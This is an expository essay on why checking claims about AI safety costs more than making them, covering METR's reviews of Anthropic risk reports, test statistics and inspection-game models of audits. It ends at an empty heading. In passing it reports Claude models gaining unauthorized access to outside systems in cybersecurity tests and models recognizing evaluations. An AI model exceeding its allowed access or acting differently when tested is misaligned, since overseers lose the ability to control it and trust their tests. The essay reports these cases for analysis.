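# The cost asymmetry between making and refuting claims about AI safety

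## Claims about AI safety and the work of checking them

Developers describe their artificial intelligence (AI) systems as safe, vendors advertise them as secure, and researchers and campaigners warn that they are dangerous. Checking such a claim usually takes far more work than making it, and the work often falls on someone other than the person who made it. This asymmetry affects which claims people check and how much weight the unchecked ones deserve.

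In early 2026, a small team took a little over seven weeks to review one section of an AI risk report. The AI developer Anthropic had concluded in the report, published in February, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was "very low". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this claim. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, its team began on March 6, when Anthropic gave it a non-public document with some of the underlying evidence. The team sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and the finished review on April 27. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this.

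The seven weeks measure elapsed time rather than labor. Besides writing the one line, Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about what the model could do, watched for signs that AI was speeding up its research, and written up the results. A fair comparison therefore has to count several kinds of work.

### Brandolini's law

Many people call the general problem Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a political talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. He had not measured the difference. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat had already complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while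 he needed long, dry dissertations to show what was missing from it.

Refuting a claim does not always take ten times as long as making it. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video about COVID-19 that he estimated had taken its maker 15 minutes. At eight hours a day, that is nearly a hundred to one. In mathematics, refuting a claim can take less time than making it, since an expert may need only minutes to find the hole in a proof that an amateur worked on for years. Selection also affects which cases people remember. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it, and people remember the cases that had already spread.

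The weaker idea, that falsehoods are easy to produce and hard to correct at the same pace, has better support. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a paper on misinformation in social media, attributes the problem partly to production costs, because inventing a story takes none of the resources that reporting one does, and generative AI has lowered the cost further. A correction then has to match the scale and speed of the original, and it doesn't help readers who never see it.

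Brandolini was talking about bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. Many statements about AI don't fit that definition but can take just as much work to check, because the work required depends largely on what the statement is about and who holds the evidence, whatever the speaker's motives.

### Four costs

Making a claim means stating it, which takes no more work than writing a sentence or recording a video. Supporting it means producing evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true. A checker may have to redo part of the supporting work and look for evidence that nobody offered. Refutation means showing that the claim is false, which takes more than finding fault with the evidence for it. In the spring of 2026, for example, METR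 found fault with Anthropic's evidence but did not refute any claim.

Brandolini compared the effort of making a claim with the effort of refuting it. In AI safety, much of the argument is about the effort needed to support a claim, and about who has the *burden of proof*, meaning the duty to produce the evidence. Whoever has that duty usually pays for the tests. This is the developer if it must show that its model is safe, or outsiders if they must show that the model is dangerous. Outsiders also start with less information.

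A claim that takes little effort to make can still be honest. Suppose a nurse posts that a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but kept no screenshot. The post took a minute to write, and it is honest and accurate. It remains unsupported, though, until someone at the hospital finds the logs, works out which version of the model was running, and asks that version the same question many times, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

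Something similar happened with Opus 4.6. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had passed without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR (2026) wrote in its original review that it would likely have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. In a separate report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, Anthropic put the overall risk from Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) again agreed but called several of the supporting claims weak. If METR is right, it would have been a mistake in both cases to infer that Anthropic's conclusion was false because it was poorly supported.

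### Who makes the claims, and who checks them

A *safety claim* is a statement that an AI system, or the company running it, keeps some harm unlikely or under control. A *danger claim* is a statement that an AI system can do, has done or is likely to do serious harm. The *claimant* is whoever makes the claim, such as a developer, vendor, researcher, campaigner or person posting online.

Developers make their most detailed claims in documents. A *model card* or *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A *risk report* gives a developer's argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 is 186 pages long. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, and anyone who wants to test the overall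 conclusion has to check them all. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and another is that the company's list of threats is good enough.

A company that sells a product built on someone else's model can advertise it as secure without publishing any test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the same problem among developers of the most advanced models, where responsible companies pay for safety work and less cautious ones can make similar claims while spending less.

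Demonstrations and viral posts can support either kind of claim. A demonstration shows a system doing something, such as a car braking for a pedestrian or an AI agent deleting a database, under conditions the demonstrator chose. A viral post may be only a screenshot and a caption. Warnings are usually predictions, which makes them hard to check. They come from inside the industry as well as from its critics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down, arguing that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its August risk report, which gave low estimates of catastrophic harm.

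A *checker* is anyone who tests a claim, inside or outside the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions that a team within Anthropic was writing its own review at the same time. Outside checkers include nonprofits such as METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, university researchers, journalists, and customers who try a product before buying it. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside checker who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

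Insiders can see a great deal, but their employer has a product to release. Outsiders are mostly free of that conflict of interest but see much less. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and public products.

### Five words for checking

People use several words for checking AI safety claims almost interchangeably. The differences are easier to see with a made-up example, in which a developer states that its chatbot's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon.

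- An *evaluation* is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Someone sends the chatbot a thousand such requests and counts how many the filter blocks.
- *Replication* means repeating an evaluation or experiment to see whether the result holds. A second team sends the thousand requests again.
- *Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws before others do. The attackers care little about the average, and look for a wording that gets past the filter.
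- *Verification*, applied here, means establishing whether the 99% figure is true. The thousand requests help, but the checker also has to ask whether they resemble real ones and whether customers get the version that the developer tested.
- An *audit* is a systematic outside examination of a company's claims, systems and practices, using non-public information. Auditors would want usage logs, interviews with staff, and a record of who can switch the filter off.

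Brundage and colleagues define evaluation, verification and audit in much the same way, except that they also count measurements of an organization as evaluation. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of different depths. Higher levels tend to cost more because the auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception as well as error, but the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

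It matters who can switch the filter off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons requests had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web covered it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filter could have passed an evaluation at any point in those eleven months. Finding the gap required knowing which conversations went through the filter, and only Anthropic knew that.

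### What a checker spends

The most visible requirement for checking claims about AI safety is expert time. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. This comes to around 27 person-weeks, or half a working year for one person. The resulting estimate had wide margins: Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

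The company being examined also spends time. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR thanked staff at each company for "substantial effort" on a process that had no established template. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Most financial auditing is instead *auditee-pays*, meaning that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

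Checking a claim that something did not happen can take a lot of computing. In July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August while the company was gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

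No outsider could have run that search without the transcripts, however large the budget. Only the developer can grant access, and that access may be partial. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the autumn assessment. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reason Anthropic gave was that the information could help other developers move faster.

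Access to private information may change how a checker reads a public claim. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public sentence was consistent with this, but someone who read only that sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

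Access usually comes with conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic still had the right to veto publication, though it did not use it and redacted nothing. Checkers also have future work to consider. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

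A checker's legal risk depends on whether they have permission to test the model. A researcher who attacks a commercial model without permission may be breaking its terms of use, and can lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are rules that protect good-faith safety research and auditing that follows established practice. Checkers who have permission often sign a nondisclosure agreement, and then have to worry about breaching it when they publish.

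Checking takes time, and developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's review of April 27 did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had introduced that same month, because the February report made no claims about it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covered stronger models, so it did not prove the old one wrong, but by then the "very low" rating applied only to models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

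## How the form of a claim sets the cost of checking it

A well-known argument in the philosophy of science treats refutation as the easier task. Karl Popper, who wrote about scientific method from the 1930s on, argued that no number of white swans can verify that all swans are white, while one black swan refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes this as an asymmetry between verification and falsification. If every claim about AI safety were like the one about swans, refutation would be the easier side, contrary to Brandolini. Some are, but for many others a single example settles little, and a few are compatible with any possible outcome.

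### Universal and existential claims

"No user can obtain instructions for a nerve agent from this chatbot" is a universal claim. It covers every user, every wording and every attempt, so the developer can't verify it by testing. A computer can check a proof that covers infinitely many cases, but developers have no such proof of what a chatbot will write. One user who obtains the instructions refutes the claim, and may need only an afternoon and an ordinary account.

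"Some AI model could design a new nerve agent" is an existential claim: it says that at least one example exists. The asymmetry is reversed for such claims, because one demonstration verifies them but no number of failed tests refutes them. A different prompt, a better tool or next year's model might still succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point about unicorns: failing to find one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

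"Some user can obtain the instructions" is the denial of "no user can", so a transcript that refutes the safety claim also verifies the danger claim. Whoever needs only one example therefore has the logical advantage, whether developer or critic. Any customer might prove a developer wrong about absolute safety, but nobody can refute a campaigner who claims only that some model, someday, could do something terrible.

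Refuting a universal claim is harder in practice than in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that bias and measurement error can produce results that only seem to conflict with a theory, and that one conflicting observation is never enough in practice. A developer who receives a damaging transcript can ask which version of the model wrote it, whether the user edited it, and whether the instructions in it would work, which may take a chemist and a laboratory to determine.

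The developer may also revise the claim. Popper allowed this if the revision led to new, testable predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. By that standard, "we have fixed the flaw and the current version refuses" is a fair reply, because anyone can try the attack again. It would be unfair to decide afterwards that the user's nerve-agent recipe doesn't count as "instructions", because that predicts nothing new. Even after a fair reply, the checker must test a new universal claim from the beginning.

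A few refusals give such a claim very little support. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received the same prompts repeatedly. About 5.5% of responses were failures even at temperature zero, the setting that makes output least random. Trying each prompt only once would have missed many of these failures.

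### Vague claims, forecasts and secret systems

Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. A claim that a risk is "very low" doesn't meet this standard until someone attaches a number to it or lists the events that would prove it wrong. Otherwise, two checkers can disagree about whether the same incident refutes the claim. They can still judge the evidence for the claim, as METR did with Anthropic's February report.

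Forecasts are often easy to check, but only after the predicted date. If someone predicts that an AI system will cause a mass-casualty attack by 2030, anyone can find out in 2031 by reading the news. Before then, a checker can examine only the reasons for the prediction, yet a warning is meant to influence decisions before the date. A forecast that gives a probability is even harder to check, because a 10% chance is compatible with the attack either happening or not happening. A long series of forecasts from the same person would show whether their 10% events happen about 10% of the time, but nobody can build up such a record on catastrophes.

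Secrecy can make even a simple universal claim hard to check. A single unfiltered conversation would disprove "Every conversation passes through our filter," but only someone with the logs can find it, as with the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

A claimant can make some of these claims easier to check by narrowing them. No number of failed attempts can refute "Some model could break into a bank," but 50 failures would refute "This model, with these tools, will break into this test network at least once in 50 attempts." The narrower claim is also less interesting, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed even if all 50 attempts fail.

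### Claims about rates

Many safety claims are about how often something goes wrong. A developer might claim that its AI agent takes a harmful action in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. No number of harmful actions strictly contradicts this, since an unlucky streak is always possible. So checkers decide in advance how improbable a result must be, if the claim is true, for them to reject the claim. A common threshold is 5%.

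To support the claim, the developer can run the agent many times and record any failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, n runs would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. So after n runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it, under regulatory requirements, to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in trials.

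Supporting a claim that an AI agent fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 a run. At that price, 30,000 runs cost about $55,000. Lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold raises the cost tenfold, so a limit of 1 in 100 costs about $550 to support and a limit of 1 in 100,000 costs about $550,000.

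Now suppose that the claim is badly wrong and the agent fails once in 1,000 runs. A checker who runs it 2,000 times, for about $3,700, will see two failures on average. If the claimed rate were true, the probability of two or more failures would be only about 1.8%, so seeing two would give the checker good grounds to reject the claim. The developer would have to spend fifteen times as much to support it.

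Two failures is only the average for 2,000 runs, though, and about 41% of the time the checker would see one or none. With 5,000 runs, for about $9,200, the checker could wait for three failures and would see at least that many about seven times in eight.

Refuting a claim costs much more when the claim is only slightly wrong. If the true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, double the claimed limit, the checker needs around 90,000 runs, or about $166,000, for a four-in-five chance of rejecting the claim at the 5% level. Developers have a similar problem supporting claims that are true by a small margin. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 runs, half the claimed limit, would complete 30,000 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time.

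How much evidence a single failure provides also depends on the harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a test of 520 prompts to compare two hypotheses about a model, one with a given harm rate and the other with half that rate. If the given rate is 1 in 100, the first hypothesis predicts about five harmful outputs and the second between two and three. One harmful output therefore favors the safer hypothesis, and a clean record favors it more strongly. If the given rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean record provides almost no evidence, while one harmful output provides about 26 times as much. Popper's asymmetry therefore reappears for rare harms, which warnings of catastrophe are usually about, while a modest test can provide useful evidence about common ones. Kaur finds that seven of eight widely used test suites are large enough to support an upper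 limit of 1 in 100 on the harm rate, but none is large enough to support 1 in 1,000.

The statement "we observed no harmful outputs" is incomplete without the number of tests. If none appear in 520 prompts, the result supports an upper limit of 1 in 174 on the rate of harmful outputs, and after 2,100 prompts the limit falls to 1 in 701. Yet when Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced models, only one measurement included both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests.

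Testing alone becomes impractical for very rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of up to a million runs on mathematics problems. Even when a model made no mistakes, the result still allowed an error rate of about 1 in 190,000, at a stricter confidence level than 95%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly concludes that road tests can't establish extremely high reliability in self-driving cars by themselves, and that other evidence would have to justify strong confidence before the tests began. Yet a high standard may be necessary, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. A chatbot that answers a million requests a day and fails once in 10,000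 will fail about 100 times a day.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur gives a standard correction. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 30,000 runs carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. To match 30,000 independent runs, the developer would need about 102,000 runs, at a cost of $188,000. The correction is only approximate. For safety-critical software, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for correlation in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed.

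The tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This criticism is weaker than it sounds because the designers meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with. Still, finding no failures on one kind of prompt doesn't show that failures on another kind are rare, unless someone can show that the two are related.

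A failure is counted only if a person or program recognizes it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports results under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and those two plus gibberish. One model, Gemma, wrote almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14% of the time, so its failure rate depends heavily on which definition the claimant picks. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

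A random sample of prompts is weak evidence about whether someone trying to cause a failure will succeed. An attacker learns from each refusal and tries again, so Kaur counts an expert's hundred connected attempts as one trial. Persistence matters most in tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which an AI agent has failed ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same limit for only 10 attempts.

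Finally, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, recognized tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so reading the outputs alone would have suggested that the newer model recognized tests less often. If a model recognized 45.5% of tests and never failed in those, 30,000 clean runs would support an upper limit on its failure rate of only about 1 in 5,500.

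It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links spoken awareness of a test to more refusals, which would make a model look safer than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error could also go the other way, since a model might misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing there is real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's statements that it was being tested had little effect on its behavior. But it also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test, a problem that more runs of the same test would not have solved.

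### Forms of claim compared

The last column of this table gives the cost of verifying the claim if it is true and the cost of refuting it if it is false.

| Claim | What would verify it | What would refute it | Which is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal: "No user can obtain X from this model" | No finite number of tests | One confirmed case of a user obtaining X | Refuting |
| Existential: "Some model could do X" | One confirmed demonstration | No finite number of tests | Verifying |
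| Narrowed: "This model will do X at least once in these 50 attempts" | One success | 50 failures | Verifying, since it can stop at the first success |
| Rate: "It fails at most 1 in 10,000 times" | Nothing with certainty; about 30,000 clean runs support it at 95% confidence | Nothing with certainty; a few failures in a few thousand runs count heavily against it | Refuting, if the true rate is far above the limit |
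| Vague: "The risk is very low" | Nothing, until the claimant says what "very low" means | Nothing, for the same reason | Neither |
| Forecast: "AI will do X by 2030" | X happening in time | The date passing without X | Both are cheap afterwards, neither before |
| Probability of a single event: "There is a 10% chance of X by 2030" | Neither outcome | Neither outcome | Neither |
| Secret system: "Our filter covers every conversation" | Complete, reliable logs | One unfiltered conversation | Refuting, for someone with the logs |

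## Why false or unsupported claims go unchecked

People who can afford to check a claim may still not do so unless they expect something in return. Claimants would have little reason to gather evidence if nobody checked, and nobody would have much reason to check if every claimant had good evidence. The inspection game, a model that political scientists and economists also apply to speeding drivers and regulated industries, describes how the decisions to gather evidence and to check it depend on each other.

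### The inspection game

A claimant wants people to believe its product is safe. It can pay s for evidence, or it can bluff by making the same claim without evidence. A checker can pay c to examine the claim or leave it alone. A check always exposes a bluff, and the claimant then loses L in sales, fines or reputation, while the checker gains V. Neither the claimant nor the checker knows what the other has chosen.

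| | Checker examines the claim | Checker leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant pays for evidence | Claimant loses s; checker loses c | Claimant loses s; checker gets nothing |
| Claimant bluffs | Claimant loses L; checker gains V − c | Neither loses anything |

If s is less than L and c is less than V, no pair of fixed choices is stable. A checker who always checks will face only claimants with evidence, so checking wastes money. Once the checker stops, claimants start bluffing, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, both sides act unpredictably.

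If claims are checked at rate q, a claimant who gathers evidence always loses s, while one who bluffs loses L when checked, or qL on average. Every claimant would bluff if qL were less than s, and none would if it were more. Some claimants will bluff while others don't only if the two are equal, which gives q = s/L. The bluffing rate, p, follows in the same way. A checker gives up c to check a claim and gains V if it is a bluff, or pV on average, so checking breaks even when p = c/V.

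Suppose that a vendor's safety tests cost $400,000, being caught in a bluff would cost it $4 million, a check costs $50,000, and catching a bluff is worth $250,000 to the checker. Checkers then examine 10% of claims, and 20% of claims are bluffs. Out of 100 claims, checkers expose two bluffs and miss 18. An unexposed claim still has an 18% chance of being a bluff, compared with 20% for all claims, so the lack of a refutation is very weak evidence in its favor.

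Since an unsupported claim can still be true, the share of false claims could be well below 20%.

The same model applies to claims of danger. A research group with a reputation to protect has a large L, which gives it a reason to gather evidence. An anonymous account that posts a warning has almost nothing to lose, so its L is close to zero. If L is smaller than s, the claimant bluffs every time, no matter how often others check.

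### Heavier penalties and promises to check

If L doubles to $8 million, the checking rate falls to 5% and the bluffing rate stays at 20%. Checkers now miss 19 bluffs in every 100 claims instead of 18. Tsebelis (1989) proved the same result for police and drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. Drivers slow down when the fine for speeding goes up. The police then have less reason to patrol, so drivers speed up again until speeding is as common as before. Tsebelis argued that economists had missed this because they treated the chance of meeting the police as independent of what drivers do, like the chance of rain.

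Rewards for good behavior fail in the same way. In the model, if a government paid half of the vendor's testing costs, the checker would check half as often and the vendor would bluff just as often. Changing the checker's incentives works better. Halving the cost of a check to $25,000 would cut bluffing to 10%.

The result depends on the checker being free to check less often. Suppose instead that a regulator commits in advance to checking 11% of claims, chosen by lottery. Bluffing now costs the vendor $440,000 on average, which is more than the tests cost, so the vendor pays for the tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which extends work by Michael Maschler, proves that an inspector who can make a binding commitment needs only the original checking rate, s/L, to get full compliance. At exactly that rate the claimant is indifferent between bluffing and complying, but any small increase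 makes complying the better choice. The regulator in the example spends $5,500 per claim on average. Heavier penalties now save money, because with an L of $8 million the regulator needs to check only slightly more than 5% of claims.

Such a promise is hard to keep. Once every vendor complies, each check costs $50,000 and finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to stop. For this reason, Tsebelis thought the police would gain nothing by choosing their patrol rate first. Maschler's view holds for a regulator that is forced to keep checking, for example by a public lottery or a protected budget, and Tsebelis's holds for one that isn't. The budget also has to last. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspected party obeys while the inspector has inspections left and breaks the rules once they run out.

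In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied commitments in which the content of a claim determines whether it is checked. In his model, a lender has to pay to find out how much a borrower's project earned. Under Townsend's assumptions the best contract is ordinary debt, where the lender investigates only if the borrower fails to pay in full. A similar rule for AI would focus on developers who say their model is too weak to need expensive safeguards, because developers who call their model dangerous and pay for the safeguards have less to gain from lying. Like the regulator, though, the lender is tempted to skip the investigation, since it costs money even when the borrower is telling the truth.

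### Objections to the model

People in laboratories don't behave quite as the model predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009) report two experiments in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* and conclude that heavier punishment does deter, because people think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other's reactions. Someone may notice that the fine has gone up without working out that inspectors will inspect less.

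Theorists also disagree about whether behavior would settle at the equilibrium rates. Tsebelis argued that it would, even if people just switched to whichever choice had given better results so far. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study the same game between two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers, with training rewards in place of money. They find that players who adjust gradually don't generally converge on the equilibrium. They therefore kept changing the rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations in a programming task by as much as 52%. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also uses a model of gradual adaptation to challenge the result that penalties make no difference.

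Real checks miss some faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. If a check of the vendor's claim caught a bluff only 32% of the time, the equilibrium checking rate would rise from 10% to 31% and the bluffing rate from 20% to 63%.

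A check that finds nothing wrong can also cost the checker more than c, for example if the company resents it and withdraws access. Agarwal and colleagues include an extra cost of this kind. If the extra cost were $50,000 in the vendor example, bluffing would rise from 20% to 33%.

A claimant can also support a claim only in part. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that charges by the length of its model's answers. The company can secretly train the model to write longer answers while keeping it hard to tell apart from the advertised version. An auditor who wants to catch this also has to avoid accusing honest companies. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an AI company has deleted people's data from a model. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete the data, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. The paper assumes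 that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the AI system, which outside checkers often don't.

Raising V to reduce bluffing can backfire if checkers differ in skill. Bova et al. (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* against rewarding AI auditors mainly for catching unsafe behavior. If companies behave well whenever they face a good auditor, good auditors catch little and earn little, so they have no reason to invest in better methods. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, where slower adoption might matter less than the harm avoided.

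### Refutation as a public good

The $250,000 in the vendor example was the checker's own gain. More realistically, much of the benefit would go to other people, such as customers who avoid a bad product. Once someone publishes a refutation, anyone can use it without paying, and using it doesn't leave less for others. Economists call such things public goods, and markets tend to supply too few of them.

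If the checker captures only $60,000 of the benefit, the bluffing rate rises to $50,000/$60,000, or 83%. The checking rate stays at 10%, so 75 of every 100 claims are bluffs that nobody catches. If the checker captures less than $50,000, checking always loses money and every claimant bluffs.

Having more potential checkers doesn't help if each waits for the others. Suppose a check costs $50,000, and ten customers would each gain $60,000 if it exposed a bluff, no matter who paid. A customer benefits from paying only if there is a bluff to catch and none of the other nine would have caught it. In equilibrium, the chance that anyone checks is still 10%, and the bluffing rate rises to about 92%. If the ten acted together, a $50,000 check could bring them $600,000, and the bluffing rate would fall to about 8%.

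False claims of danger often have a more motivated opponent than false claims of safety. When a false warning targets a developer's product, the developer gets much of the benefit of refuting it and already has the logs, although the public may not trust its answer. A false claim of safety may have no such opponent except a competitor. A false warning about AI in general also lacks one, because no single company loses enough from it to pay for the refutation.

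### When claims arrive faster than checks finish

Even well-paid checkers can check only so many claims. Suppose 12 claims a month deserve a check and a team can check eight. The backlog grows by four a month and reaches 48 after a year, so a new claim then has to wait six months.

A team can fall behind even if it has enough capacity on average, because claims arrive irregularly and some checks take longer than others. Under the simplest assumptions about this randomness, the average number of months from a claim's arrival to the end of its check is 1 divided by the difference between how many checks the team can finish each month and how many claims arrive. For a team that can finish ten checks a month, that average is half a month if eight claims arrive each month, two months if 9.5 arrive, and ten months if 9.9 arrive.

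In AI, claims also leave the backlog without being checked, because developers replace the models they were about. If a model lasts four months and the team works through its 12 claims a month in order of arrival, a third of the claims eventually expire unchecked, and the checks the team finishes are about models close to retirement. Checking the newest claims first would at least produce usable results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They also call for more audit providers and for automated monitoring of the fast-changing parts of a system.

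A backlog can encourage bluffing as well as cause delays. Suppose that vendors use AI to write 1,000 safety claims a month and checkers can examine 50. A vendor then faces at most a 5% chance of a check, so a bluff costs it at most $200,000 on average. That is half the price of the tests, so every vendor bluffs. To change that, checkers would have to examine more than 100 claims a month, or the penalty L would have to exceed $8 million. Heavier penalties do reduce bluffing here, because the checkers are already at full capacity and have no reason to cut back.

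Random sampling lets checkers with limited capacity cover more claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent had to justify its decisions to another, with the audit rate fixed at 30%. Verifying a few randomly chosen statements in each audit led to safety outcomes comparable to full audits. This fits the theory that a committed checker can deter bluffing without checking everything, though companies may react differently from AI agents in a simulation.

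### What silence reveals

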